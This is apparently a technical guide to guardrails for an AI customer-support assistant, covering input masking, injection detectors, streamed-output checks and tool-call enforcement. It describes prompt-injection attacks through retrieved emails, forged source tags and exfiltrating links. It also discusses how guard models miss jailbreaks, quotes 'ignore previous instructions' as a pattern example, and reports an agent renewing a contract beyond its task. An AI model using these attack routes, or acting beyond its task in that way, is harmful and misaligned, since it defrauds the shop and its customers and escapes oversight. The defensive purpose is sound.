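Blocking is the usual response, and it fits when the possible damage is serious or when an honest user can easily rephrase. It needs care in a conversation because a filter may also check earlier messages. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* warns that the Granite Guardian filter reads the complete chat history, so every message after a flagged one also fails. An application with such a filter has to remove the flagged message from the history before the user can continue.

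Masking works when the problem is a piece of data that can be removed and the rest of the message is still useful, as with a card number in a complaint. Bedrock offers masking only for sensitive information, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. That restriction makes sense because cutting one suspicious sentence out of a hostile email leaves the rest of the attacker's text in the prompt.

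Rewriting a reply works well for faults of form, such as the wrong format or a rude word, but it is risky where the exact wording matters. The "fix" action in Guardrails AI turns "damn you!" into "you!", which does no harm, but a similar deletion in a sentence about the returns policy could change what the shop has promised. Asking the model to try again requires another call, and any hostile text is still in the context for the second attempt. The new answer also needs the same checks.

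Sending a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's capability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless question sets off the check still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so the operator can use a more sensitive check than it could if it refused every flagged request. This does little against prompt injection, because a weaker model with the same refund function can do the same damage and may be easier to fool. The shop would also have to remove the function.

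Human review works best for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for a person to judge, such as a refund over €100. Meta's LlamaFirewall has a verdict for this, alongside "allow" and "block". Human review works poorly for ordinary chat traffic. When attacks are rare, most flagged messages can be harmless, and a reviewer who approves harmless messages all day will soon approve harmful ones too.

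Most products can also record a hit and let the text through. Amazon calls this detect mode, Microsoft calls it annotating, and it is the right way to try out a new check on real traffic. Someone should be responsible for ending the trial on a set date, because people who see detections on a dashboard can easily assume the system is protected.

### Matching the choice to the deployment

Keeping one policy across several applications is mostly an organisational problem, and cloud services handle it differently. Since April 2026, a security team can set a guardrail once and have Amazon apply it to every model call made through Bedrock in all the company's accounts, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) explains. Departments and applications can add their own guardrails, and the service enforces all of them together. In Microsoft's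 system, an agent's guardrail replaces the underlying model's, so if the security team puts a strict guardrail on the model and a product team gives its agent a lax one, only the lax one applies. Microsoft also lets administrators mandate minimum controls, but a company that builds agents there should confirm that these controls apply to its agents.

Independence from the model vendor is worth some expense. A check from the same company as the model may share the model's blind spots and makes switching models harder. AWS lets customers use its guardrails on models from OpenAI and Google through a separate interface, so the shop could change models and keep its policy, though it would then depend on Amazon for that policy.

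With a single assistant, the shop should start with a library, since its riskiest flows are retrieved emails and refund calls, which are easiest to tell apart inside the application. It can leave the model host's filters on as a second layer. A gateway becomes useful once other teams in the company build their own assistants, but it should supplement the checks inside each application, which have information the gateway lacks.

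| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Independence from the model vendor | Effort of one policy across applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the application (NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI) | Access to identity, separate documents and tool calls | Runs only where developers call it | High, if the guard models come from elsewhere | High: every team installs and updates it |
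| Gateway (agentgateway, Redpanda) | Covers applications in any programming language | Receives a mixed prompt; direct connections bypass it | High | Low, once all traffic goes through it |
| Separate cloud service (Bedrock's separate interface, Model Armor) | The vendor keeps the detectors current | Text leaves the company; the caller has to enforce the verdict | High, if another company sells it | Medium: shared settings, but each application makes its own calls |
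| Check at the model host (Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry) | Almost no code to write | Covers one host; defaults may skip some text | Low if the host also makes the model, otherwise medium | Low within one host, repeated for each further host |
| Probe inside the model | Reuses numbers the model has already computed | Needs access to the model's internals and retraining for each new model | None with a hosted model; high for a company that runs its own | High, unless all applications share one model |

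## Checking requests and retrieved text before the model reads them

Input checks run in sequence, and each one receives the text as the earlier ones left it. A badly ordered set can therefore fail even if every check in it is sound. For example, a classifier that runs before a decoding step checks only the unreadable version, the problem that Schwarz's conversion tests pointed to. The following order works for the furniture shop's assistant:

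| Order | Check | Text it covers | Exact or statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and rate limits | The request as a whole | Exact |
| 2 | Size, format and character normalisation | All incoming text | Exact |
| 3 | Masking of personal data and secrets | All incoming text | Exact for card numbers and many access keys, statistical for names and addresses |
| 4 | Topic limits | The customer's message | Mostly statistical |
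| 5 | Classifier for harmful requests | The customer's message | Statistical |
| 6 | Detector for injected instructions | The customer's message, retrieved text and tool results | Statistical |

Exact checks follow fixed rules, such as a maximum of 4,000 characters, while statistical checks are trained on examples. The first two checks take little compute and reduce the work left for the slower ones. Checks that change the text run before checks that judge it, so that the classifiers and the model receive the same version. The injection detector runs last because the application doesn't fetch emails and order records until it has accepted the message. Steps 2, 3 and 6 then run again on the fetched text. Some deployments run the statistical checks alongside the model to save time, but masking must always finish before the model starts.

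### Identity, format and topic

The application first confirms who the customer is, because retrieval and refunds both depend on it. A rate limit then caps the number of messages one account can send, which also limits an attacker's attempts to get past the statistical checks that follow. If a classifier catches 90% of attacks and an attacker sends 20 variants, each with an independent chance of being caught, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends real-time analysis of high denial rates in agents' logs, and monitoring customers' denial rates is useful too. Besides blocking, OWASP lists slowing the traffic down and passing the case to a person as possible responses.

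Format rules reject input that the application has no use for. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security controls, calls for explicit checks of all input for size, data type and acceptable ranges or formats, as quoted in *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling* (2026). If the shop's order numbers have eight digits, the application can refuse anything else in that field. For text that ends up in a command line, CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, similarly advises allowing only a safe set of characters instead of trying to neutralise every dangerous one. Restricting characters doesn't work for the message itself, because an attacker can write a prompt injection entirely in ordinary letters.

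Character normalisation converts different encodings of the same text into one form. Hussain, in *BSI*, lists several hiding places for text, including invisible font colours, metadata, ZIP archives and Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The application should extract or decode such content before any classifier runs, or reject it. It should also pass the normalised version to the model, since otherwise the model receives unchecked text. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. A rule that deletes all invisible characters, for instance, would garble some customers' messages, because correct Persian spelling uses one.

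A topic limit keeps a furniture shop's assistant to orders, deliveries and returns. It can come before the harm classifier because the shop has no reason to discuss either explosives or tax law, and the same short refusal fits both. The self-harm check should still run on off-topic messages, because telling a customer who mentions suicide that the assistant only handles orders would be a terrible answer.

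### Masking on the support assistant

Masking comes before the classifiers because some of them run as outside services, which don't need a customer's card number. For example, a customer might write: "Anna Keller here. The Charlotte table in order 48213307 arrived cracked. Please refund €80 to card 4111 1111 1111 1111 and confirm to anna@example.com."

The shop needs more than one method to detect personal data. Text patterns can find the email address and the sixteen-digit card number, and the checksum built into card numbers rules out about nine in ten random numbers of that length. Names have no fixed form, so the shop also needs a small model that tags names and addresses. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) mentions GLiNER Guard as a model that tags personal data.

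The application then swaps each value for a placeholder, also called a token, and stores the pair in a lookup table, as LLM Guard does with its vault. The model receives a message from PERSON-1 about the Charlotte table, with CARD-1 and EMAIL-1 in place of the other details. Its reply might thank PERSON-1 and promise a confirmation to EMAIL-1. Before the customer sees the reply, the application restores the name and email address and shows only the last four digits of the card. The refund software doesn't need the card number the customer typed if it refunds the card on the order.

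Restoration needs limits because it puts real data back into text that the model wrote. Each conversation needs its own table, or an attacker could type "CARD-1" and receive another customer's number. The application should never restore values inside a web address. Instructions injected through an email could make the model add EMAIL-1 to the end of a link, and restoration would then leak the real address by putting it in the link.

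Masking can miss a card number if the customer writes it in words, splits it across two messages or sends a photograph of the card. The mistake is hard to undo because the number then goes to the model's provider, and perhaps into logs and the stored summary.

Masking too much causes other problems. If the tagger mistakes "Charlotte", the name of a table, for a person, the assistant searches the help pages for a "PERSON-2 table", finds nothing and may tell the customer that the shop doesn't sell it. If the tagger masks every place name, the assistant can't answer whether the shop delivers to Lyon. The shop can exempt its product names and order numbers from masking, and mask the street but leave the town. Passwords and access keys are simpler to handle because no reply should ever repeat them, so the application can delete them permanently.

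### How a detector reaches a verdict

A pattern rule checks whether text exactly matches a fixed description, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". It is a poor test of intent because it misses paraphrases and flags messages from customers who are quoting a suspicious email. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that rules handle keyword matches well but can perform poorly on satire and coded language.

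A small encoder classifier processes the whole text in one pass and outputs a probability. In Chen's design, the encoder turns the text into a list of numbers *h*, and a final layer computes a score for each class with the same formula as a probe, *s = w · h + b*. With *s₁* as the score for "harmful" and *s₀* as the score for "harmless", the probability of harm is

*P* = exp(*s₁*) / (exp(*s₀*) + exp(*s₁*))

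If *s₁* is 1.2 and *s₀* is −0.4, *P* is about 0.83. The application compares *P* with a threshold to decide whether to block the message. A threshold of 0.5 would block this one, while a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. An application can also use two thresholds and send messages that score between them to a slower check.

*RAISED* (2026) describes a working example that runs Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier, on every new tool response. The score in this setup measures safety, so if it is below 0.5, the software replaces the whole response with a notice that it has omitted the data. A developer who assumed that a high score meant danger would block harmless documents and let attacks through.

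*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) explains why a detector that does well in tests can still be a bad guardrail. The detector may rank most attacks above most harmless prompts, yet have no threshold that stops attacks without blocking too many legitimate users. Its scores can also misstate how likely a message is to be harmful. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 83% of the messages that score near 0.83 are harmful. Chen found an average gap of 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a classifier based on word counts, compared with about one point in the trained encoder.

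Encoders can also react too strongly to single words. Before Chen trained the encoder on legal questions, it flagged 85 of 238 harmless ones, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article. Faulty training labels probably contribute to this. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro review publicly available safety datasets in which many labels were based on keywords, and changed about 21% of the labels. In the text data, 9,738 of the 10,079 changes turned a "failed" label into "passed". The three work for the company that built Protect, and they checked only a sample of the new labels.

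Guard models such as Llama Guard 4 are language models that label text according to a written policy supplied with it. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and name any violated categories on the second. Developers can rewrite the categories. Meta optimised the model for English, so a shop with customers in several countries has to test the other languages itself.

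Ordinary code then has to turn the generated word into a verdict. Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* describes a wrapper that supports earlier versions of the model. The wrapper fails a text if the answer contains "unsafe" and passes it otherwise, so an empty or garbled answer counts as a pass. A safer rule would pass a text only if the answer is explicitly "safe".

Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. The software treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team trained a stricter and a more permissive model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and marked items as controversial when the two disagreed. Those items may not match what a particular company considers borderline.

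OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels text using a policy the developer supplies, and reasons about that policy before giving a label. OpenAI recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and four to six borderline examples. The model can return only a 0 or 1, or include the rule it applied and a short rationale. A new policy takes effect immediately, without retraining. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, and that the model is slow.

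A guard model that can follow written instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, and it scored only 0.51 out of 1 for resisting messages that tried to dictate its answer.

A generalist judge is an ordinary language model with the question in its prompt. In *AgentWatcher* (2026), the prompt contains the user's task, the untrusted text, the agent's response and written rules on what counts as an injection. The monitoring model reasons first, then answers yes or no and quotes the injected instruction. Because it needs the agent's response, this check can only run after the agent's model has read the text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses a prompt that also works before the model reads the text. The judge receives the user's request and one tool output, and decides whether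 the output is an attempt to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for.

### Harmful requests and injected instructions

A harm classifier determines whether the user wants something harmful. An injection detector determines whether a text is giving the model orders that its source has no authority to give. Neither answer settles the other, as some examples from the shop show:

| Text | Harmful request? | Unauthorised orders to the model? |
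|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for €80 back for a cracked table | No | No |
| A customer asks how to make a bomb from wood varnish | Yes | No |
| An old email tells the assistant to refund the order in full | No | Yes |
| A customer tells the model to drop its rules and explain the bomb | Yes | Yes |

A deployment with only a harm classifier is likely to miss the old email because it is a polite sentence about a refund. The 14 default categories that Meta lists for Llama Guard don't include prompt injection. Qwen3Guard has a "jailbreak" category that includes attempts to override the system instructions, but its prompt is designed to assess the user's latest message or the assistant's reply, not a retrieved document. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of a model that answers fixed questions about a text, uses separate questions for injection, jailbreaks and harmful content, each with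 its own criteria for yes and no.

Injections are hard to detect because harmless documents are full of instructions. The shop's help pages tell customers to photograph the damage and keep the packaging. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested 15 injection detectors and left out two others that flagged every harmless passage from README files, which typically explain how to install and use software. Whether an instruction is an attack often depends on its source and what the user wanted, but only one of the 15 detectors could accept the user's request as input, and its documentation doesn't mention the feature.

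A check on the customer's message doesn't cover text that arrives later, so the application has to run the detector on each retrieved passage and tool result. Checking them separately also lets the application drop one flagged email and keep the rest.

### Source labels on retrieved text

The application knows where a passage comes from when it fetches it, and should record the source then. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes a tag with three parts: the channel, the person or system behind the text, and the device. For an old email, the shop would record the support mailbox, the sender's address and an unknown device. The system's owner assigns trust to the sender and device, never to a whole channel such as the mailbox.

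The application can act on a label directly, for instance by refusing to put a stranger's email into the prompt. It can also write the label into the prompt, but this is much weaker protection because the label is then just more text in the same sequence. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building origin labels into the model's internal computation, which the shop can't do with a hosted model.

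A written label is also easy to forge. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares it to an email header, because the claim about the source is part of the content. If the prompt marks the end of each email with a tag, an attacker can type that tag in the middle of an email and follow it with a line that appears to come from the shop's manager. Normalisation should therefore remove anything in the incoming text that imitates the application's markers.

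Models also differ in how well they respect labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) planted items in the memory of assistants built on six models and labelled each item with its source. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on four of the models, 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama. All six chose the trusted entry in each of the 990 cases that offered both a trusted and an untrusted one, so the attacks succeeded when the model had no trusted entry to use. When software outside the model enforced the labels, no planted item succeeded on five of the six. The paper's case for enforcement is convincing even for the models that did well, because a company can't know in advance how its model will treat labels, and an update can change the behaviour.

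The quarantined model call from the trust map is one form of enforcement. NCC Group describes a stricter version where the model that can call functions receives a placeholder instead of the quarantined model's output.

### The BSI's guide to evasion attacks

Germany's BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* in November 2025. Evasion attacks happen while a system is running rather than during training, and include jailbreaks and prompt injections (Paganini, 2025, *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). The guide is for developers and IT managers who use a ready-made model, as the shop and most other companies do.

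According to Hussain, the BSI recommends filtering before and after the model, and using special markers or XML tags to separate system instructions from user data. It also proposes a baseline for projects, which Hussain says includes structured prompts, the fewest possible actions for the model, and labels and reasoning that make the model's output traceable. Hussain does not list filters as part of the baseline, although the list may be incomplete. The labels mark text that the model has produced, so a team that adopts the baseline still has to add source labels to the text it retrieves.

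The BSI warns that no single solution is bulletproof, according to The Decoder. This warning applies to all of these measures. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) reports that the agency compiled the measures from public sources and verified that existing tools or software libraries already include them. A measure's availability does not show how many attacks it stops, and the BSI says that the practical value depends strongly on the individual case. The agency expects the attacks to develop as fast as the models and tells readers to follow the research themselves.

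## Checking responses, including ones shown as they are written

A check on the response can judge the actual text, while an input check has to predict what the model will do with a message. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Other faults appear only in the response. The assistant may reveal an access key from its context, promise a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow, or include a link that sends data to a stranger as soon as a browser loads it.

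Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, measured how much better guard models perform when they see the model's answer as well as the request. They attacked GPT-4o with four jailbreak methods and gave a small version of Qwen3Guard either the request alone or the request with the finished answer. On average, 55.7% of attacks succeeded with the request alone and 30.3% with both. Wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive requests also fell, from 26.2% to 17.1%. A second guard model improved much less, with attack success falling from 24.6% to 22.1%. Against one method, WordGame, Qwen3Guard did slightly worse with the answer, probably because WordGame disguises the answer as well as the request. An output check therefore works better as an addition to an input check than as a replacement for it.

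### Types of output check

Schema validation checks the form of a response. The furniture shop could require the model to return structured data with four fields: the reply text, an order number, a complaint category and the name of a link. Ordinary code then confirms that the order number has eight digits and that the category is one of the five allowed. This check is exact and takes almost no time, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. The number 48213307 passes even if the order belongs to someone else, so the application also has to compare it with the customer's orders.

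Links and code need their own checks because another program acts on them. A list of approved sites makes leaks through links and images less likely, but it did not stop EchoLeak. The shop can avoid the problem by never displaying an address that the model wrote. Instead, the model returns a name such as "returns-form", and the application inserts the address from its own table. The application should also escape the reply text, converting characters such as angle brackets so that the browser displays code instead of running it. A coding assistant, however, produces code that somebody will run. Running that code in a sandbox is safer than scanning it for dangerous commands, because a scan can miss a command that the code assembles while it runs.

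A scan of the reply for secrets and personal data can use the same patterns and taggers as input masking, but it should allow the customer's own email address and nobody else's. If the application masked all incoming text, the draft should contain only placeholders, so a real address in it was either leaked or made up. The scan therefore has to run before the application restores the real values. For passwords and access keys, the application can also search for the exact values it holds. Both methods fail if a user persuades the model to spell a key backwards or encode it, so the best protection is to keep keys out of the context.

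A groundedness check compares a draft response with source documents to find claims the sources don't support. Suppose the draft reads, "We'll refund you within three days, including delivery." The check splits this into two claims, finds the relevant passage on the help pages and uses a model to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. If the refund period on the page is 14 days, the first claim fails. Code can compare amounts and dates directly with the order record, which is more reliable than using a model.

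The comparison is reliable only if its sources are. If an attacker has planted an email stating that the shop always refunds twice the price, a reply that repeats this will pass a comparison with that email. The shop should compare claims about policy only with its help pages, and claims about an order only with the fields its own software wrote.

### Judging the answer with or without the request

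Harm classifiers can receive the answer alone or together with the request. The request often matters. Lenin and colleagues point out that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. But a classifier that receives both texts may learn to classify the request instead of the answer.

Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of their own guard model. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers, each with one request, one safe answer and one answer that turned harmful partway through. The model correctly flagged only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and never flagged the safe answer alone. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

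The cause was the training data, in which 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. A model can score well on such data by classifying the request instead of the answer. An output check with this fault largely repeats the input check, so a jailbreak that gets past one is likely to get past the other.

The team then trained a copy of the model on 106,043 more answers, most of them in matched pairs, and averaged its weights with those of the first version. On six standard test sets, the detection rate rose from 69.8% to 80.5% and the false-positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%. The gain may be smaller on other data, because the team designed the new training answers partly around errors on those test sets. A buyer can run a simple version of the paired test on any product by submitting a dangerous request once with a polite refusal and once with a harmful answer. If the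 guard model flags the refusal, it is classifying the request instead of the response.

### Three ways to check a streamed answer

Most chat applications stream the answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing. An output check then has to finish before each piece appears, or the user may read harmful text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: checking the whole answer at the end, pausing the model after each sentence for a check, and checking each sentence while the model writes the next one. In the third arrangement, the application holds each sentence in a buffer and displays it only after it passes.

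The total time *T* in seconds is:

- whole answer at the end: *T* = *N*/*v* + *D*
- pause after each sentence: *T* = *N*/*v* + *M* · *D*
- overlapped: *T* = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) · *Δ* + *D*, where *Δ* = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

*N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *v* is the model's speed in tokens per second, so the model takes *N*/*v* seconds to write the answer. *M* is the number of sentences, and *D* is the average time one check takes. *N*/*M* is the average sentence length in tokens, and dividing it by *v* gives the average time to write a sentence. *Δ* is the extra wait when a check takes longer than writing the next sentence, and it is zero when the check finishes first. The model has nothing left to write while the last sentence is checked, so that check always adds the full *D*.

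In Yu and colleagues' test data, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would need 3.2 seconds for that answer and 0.2 seconds for each ten-token sentence, so every check except the last would finish while the model is still writing.

| Arrangement | First sentence appears after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|
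| Whole answer at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause after each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Overlapped | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

These times leave out the model's processing of the prompt. The overlapped arrangement finishes as early as a single check at the end, and the customer can start reading three seconds sooner. It falls behind when the model writes more than about 278 tokens a second, because ten tokens then take less than 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the formula gives 107 milliseconds of added delay (Yu and colleagues report 102.5), compared with 576 for pausing.

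A slow guard model changes the result much more than a fast language model does. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a range of guard models run in batches of eight. WildGuard, which gives a verdict directly, took 74 milliseconds per input, so its checks would still fit within the 0.2 seconds. The largest GuardReasoner model, which writes out its reasons first, took 792 milliseconds. At that speed, the overlapped arrangement would take about 12.9 seconds for the same answer, compared with 4.0 seconds for one check at the end.

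Yu and colleagues calculated the delays by replaying finished answers, not by running a live service. Their software cuts text at commas as well as full stops, so their "sentences" are shorter than ordinary ones. It has no special rule for decimals or web addresses, so it would cut "€1,249.50" twice. The shop should keep prices and links whole. Longer pieces give the guard model more context, but the customer would wait half a second for a 25-token sentence to be written.

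The cloud services offer a similar choice. By default, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks until it has checked them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Azure also buffers text by default, but its asynchronous filter displays text immediately and checks it afterwards. According to Microsoft's *content streaming*, the warning can come in steps of up to about 1,000 characters. That is longer than a typical 160-token answer, so a customer could read all of a harmful reply before the warning. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that this mode might show some harmful passages and initially restricted it to approved customers. The shop has little reason to use it, since buffering adds so little delay.

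### Patterns that arrive in pieces

Exact patterns are harder to apply to streamed text because a match can begin in one chunk and end in another. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes software that records how far each pattern has matched and uses that record to check each new chunk before releasing it. Rescanning the last few characters isn't enough when a pattern allows any amount of text between its first and last words. New text can also undo a match. For example, a rule for the whole word "cat" matches text that ends in "cat", but no longer matches if the next letter is "s".

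Frost, whose company uses the software, compared it with a full rescan at every chunk. The two made identical decisions in all 101,653 test cases. This shows that the software applies its patterns correctly, but Frost notes that it doesn't show whether the patterns cover all harmful text.

Withholding the last chunk is enough for a forbidden phrase but too late for a secret. If a 40-character key arrives in eight-character chunks, the user already has 32 characters by the time the pattern is complete. The application should hold text back as soon as it could be the start of a key, which is easiest for keys that begin with a fixed prefix. It also has to hold back incomplete placeholders, since "EMAIL-1" may arrive as "EMAIL-" followed by "1".

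### How SentGuard judges a partial answer

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, their guard model for the overlapped arrangement, on about 60,000 whole and partial conversations. For each harmful answer, they marked the first sentence with evidence of harm. They labeled partial answers unsafe if they included that sentence and safe if they stopped before it. They trained the four-billion-parameter model on whole answers first, then on a mixture of whole and partial ones. The model gives its verdict ("safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe") before its reasons, so the application can act without waiting for the reasons. In the streaming tests, "uncertain" also counted as an alarm.

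Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and raised a false alarm on 7.4% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. On WildGuardTest, training on partial answers raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

Repeated checks make false alarms more common, because any one check can stop a harmless answer. If each sentence were checked once, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in 16 sentences would be 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 7.7%. A threshold that works for finished answers may therefore be too sensitive for streaming.

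The detection figure also needs some caution because Yu and colleagues count the two sentences from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harm. A guard model that reacted only to the request would also score well on this measure. SentGuard is instructed to judge only the answer, and its training data includes safe and unsafe answers to similar requests. Both should discourage it from relying on the request, but a paired test like Lenin and colleagues' would be better evidence.

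### Forecasting harm

SentGuard acts only after some evidence of harm appears in the text. StreamGuard, a guard model introduced in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), is instead trained to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For example, the words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no usable instruction, but most ways of finishing the sentence would.

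To produce training targets, the team took partial answers and had four language models write four continuations of each. An existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, then gave every completed answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The target for the partial answer is the average score:

*V* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₆ are the scores of the 16 completed answers. If 12 answers score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the request and the partial answer, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when it is running. It scores the answer after every token and raises an alarm when two scores in a row exceed the threshold, normally 0.5.

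Kavumba and colleagues tested the largest version of StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the answers, late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. The comparable version of Qwen3Guard was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. On harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions, their false-positive rates were 4.5% and 4.6%.

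This is a modest improvement, but the test gives little evidence about long answers that turn harmful late, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the examples. An alarm can also count as on time when most of the harmful sentence is already on the screen. An application that holds back whole sentences would avoid that.

The forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of the harmful answers when Llama 3 8B was the only source, compared with 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B was the only source. StreamGuard has learned what a few models tend to write next, but the shop's model might have refused at the same point. A forecast can therefore stop an answer that contains nothing harmful and would never have contained anything harmful, which is hard to explain to a customer.

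### Judging early or late

An early verdict rests on little text and stops more harmless answers, while a late one may come after the user has read the harmful part. Kavumba and colleagues' experiments put numbers on this. They trained versions of StreamGuard on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average:

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
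| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Using the average score instead of the lowest raises timely alarms by ten percentage points and false positives by 0.4, which is clearly worthwhile. Using the highest score instead of the average raises timely alarms by only another 2.5 points and false positives by 2.3. That is a bad trade for a furniture shop, where nearly all answers are harmless, but a service that handles dangerous technical subjects might accept it.

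Lenin and colleagues found a similar conflict. In one round of their work, a version trained only to correct the guard model's errors caught 72.6% of answers that turned harmful partway through, compared with 47.6% for the averaged version. But it scored lower overall on the six standard test sets, at 76.3 compared with 81.0. Someone who picks a guard model by its benchmark average could therefore choose the one that is worse at catching answers that turn harmful partway through, which is the purpose of streaming checks.

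A second check can reduce false alarms without making the first one less sensitive. In Wang and colleagues' design, a fast guard model checks every token, and an alarm starts a slower check that predicts the rest of the answer and reasons about it before giving a verdict. The application stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. With GPT-4o, this reduced wrongful refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The model keeps writing during the second check, so the application should stop displaying new text at the first alarm and resume if the second check finds the answer safe.

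The delay can also depend on how much damage a response could do. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer when an operator can't tolerate any leak of the most severe kinds of content. The shop could stream general advice sentence by sentence but hold back any reply that mentions a refund until the groundedness check has finished. Structured data that another program will use should not be streamed, because a schema check needs the complete object.

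### Withdrawing a half-shown answer

Even with a buffer, an application will sometimes have to withdraw text that the user has already read, since a harmless sentence can become harmful when the next one completes it. It should then do the following:

1. Stop the model, discard the text in the buffer and cancel any action that depends on the answer.
2. Remove the visible part and replace it with a message that the shop wrote in advance. The message should not look like a connection error, or the customer will simply try again.
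3. Delete the withdrawn answer from the conversation history and keep it out of the stored summary. If the request caused the problem, it has to go too.
4. Keep a copy with restricted access, and record how much of it the customer saw.
5. Limit automatic retries, because each attempt may reveal a different fragment.

The application still has some work to do when the model's provider runs the check. According to Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, the API marks a stopped response as a refusal but supplies no message for the user. The application has to remove or change the refused turn, or the refusals continue. The customer still pays for the tokens written before the stop. In a newer version of the documentation, the API also returns a category, such as "cyber", which the application can use to choose a message.

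The customer may have read a reply before a check removes it, so the shop should replace it with a message that suits the problem. If the assistant has shown "We'll refund you in full" and the reply then fails the groundedness check, the customer may already be relying on the promise. The shop should state that it has not approved a refund and offer to connect them with a member of staff. If the check stopped an answer about self-harm, the replacement should include details of where to find help. After a likely false alarm, an apology and a way to reach a person are more useful than a warning about policy.

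## Checking tool calls before they run

A bad tool call does its damage as soon as the software runs it, whereas someone who reads a bad reply can still doubt it or ask a member of staff. Nobody reviews a refund request before it runs unless the shop arranges for that. A tool call is also easier to check than a reply, because the checks don't require judging what a whole text means. It consists of a tool's name and a few arguments, which code can compare with information the shop already has, such as who is logged in, what that customer bought and how much the shop has already refunded. The shop may also be able to check where each argument came from.

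A tool call can have valid arguments and still fall outside the agent's task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which was not part of the task. The check therefore has to cover what the task allows as well as what the agent's credentials can reach.

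### From proposal to payment

Suppose the furniture shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount and one of five complaint categories. It has no field for a card number, because the shop always refunds the card that paid for the order, and the application takes the customer's identity from the login. A model following an injected instruction to pay somebody else has nowhere to enter the account details. The newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly recommends giving an agent a fixed database query with blanks to fill in instead of open access to the database.

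When the model proposes a refund, an enforcement point outside the model takes over:

1. It validates the schema. The amount must be a positive number, for example, and extra fields are an error.
2. It looks up the policy for this tool, this customer and this task. If no policy allows the call, it stops there.
3. It checks the limits against the shop's own records, never against figures from the conversation.
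4. It asks for approval if the policy requires it. OpenAI advises giving reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The approval should cover only those exact arguments, so a changed amount needs a new one.
5. It obtains a short-lived credential for this one action.
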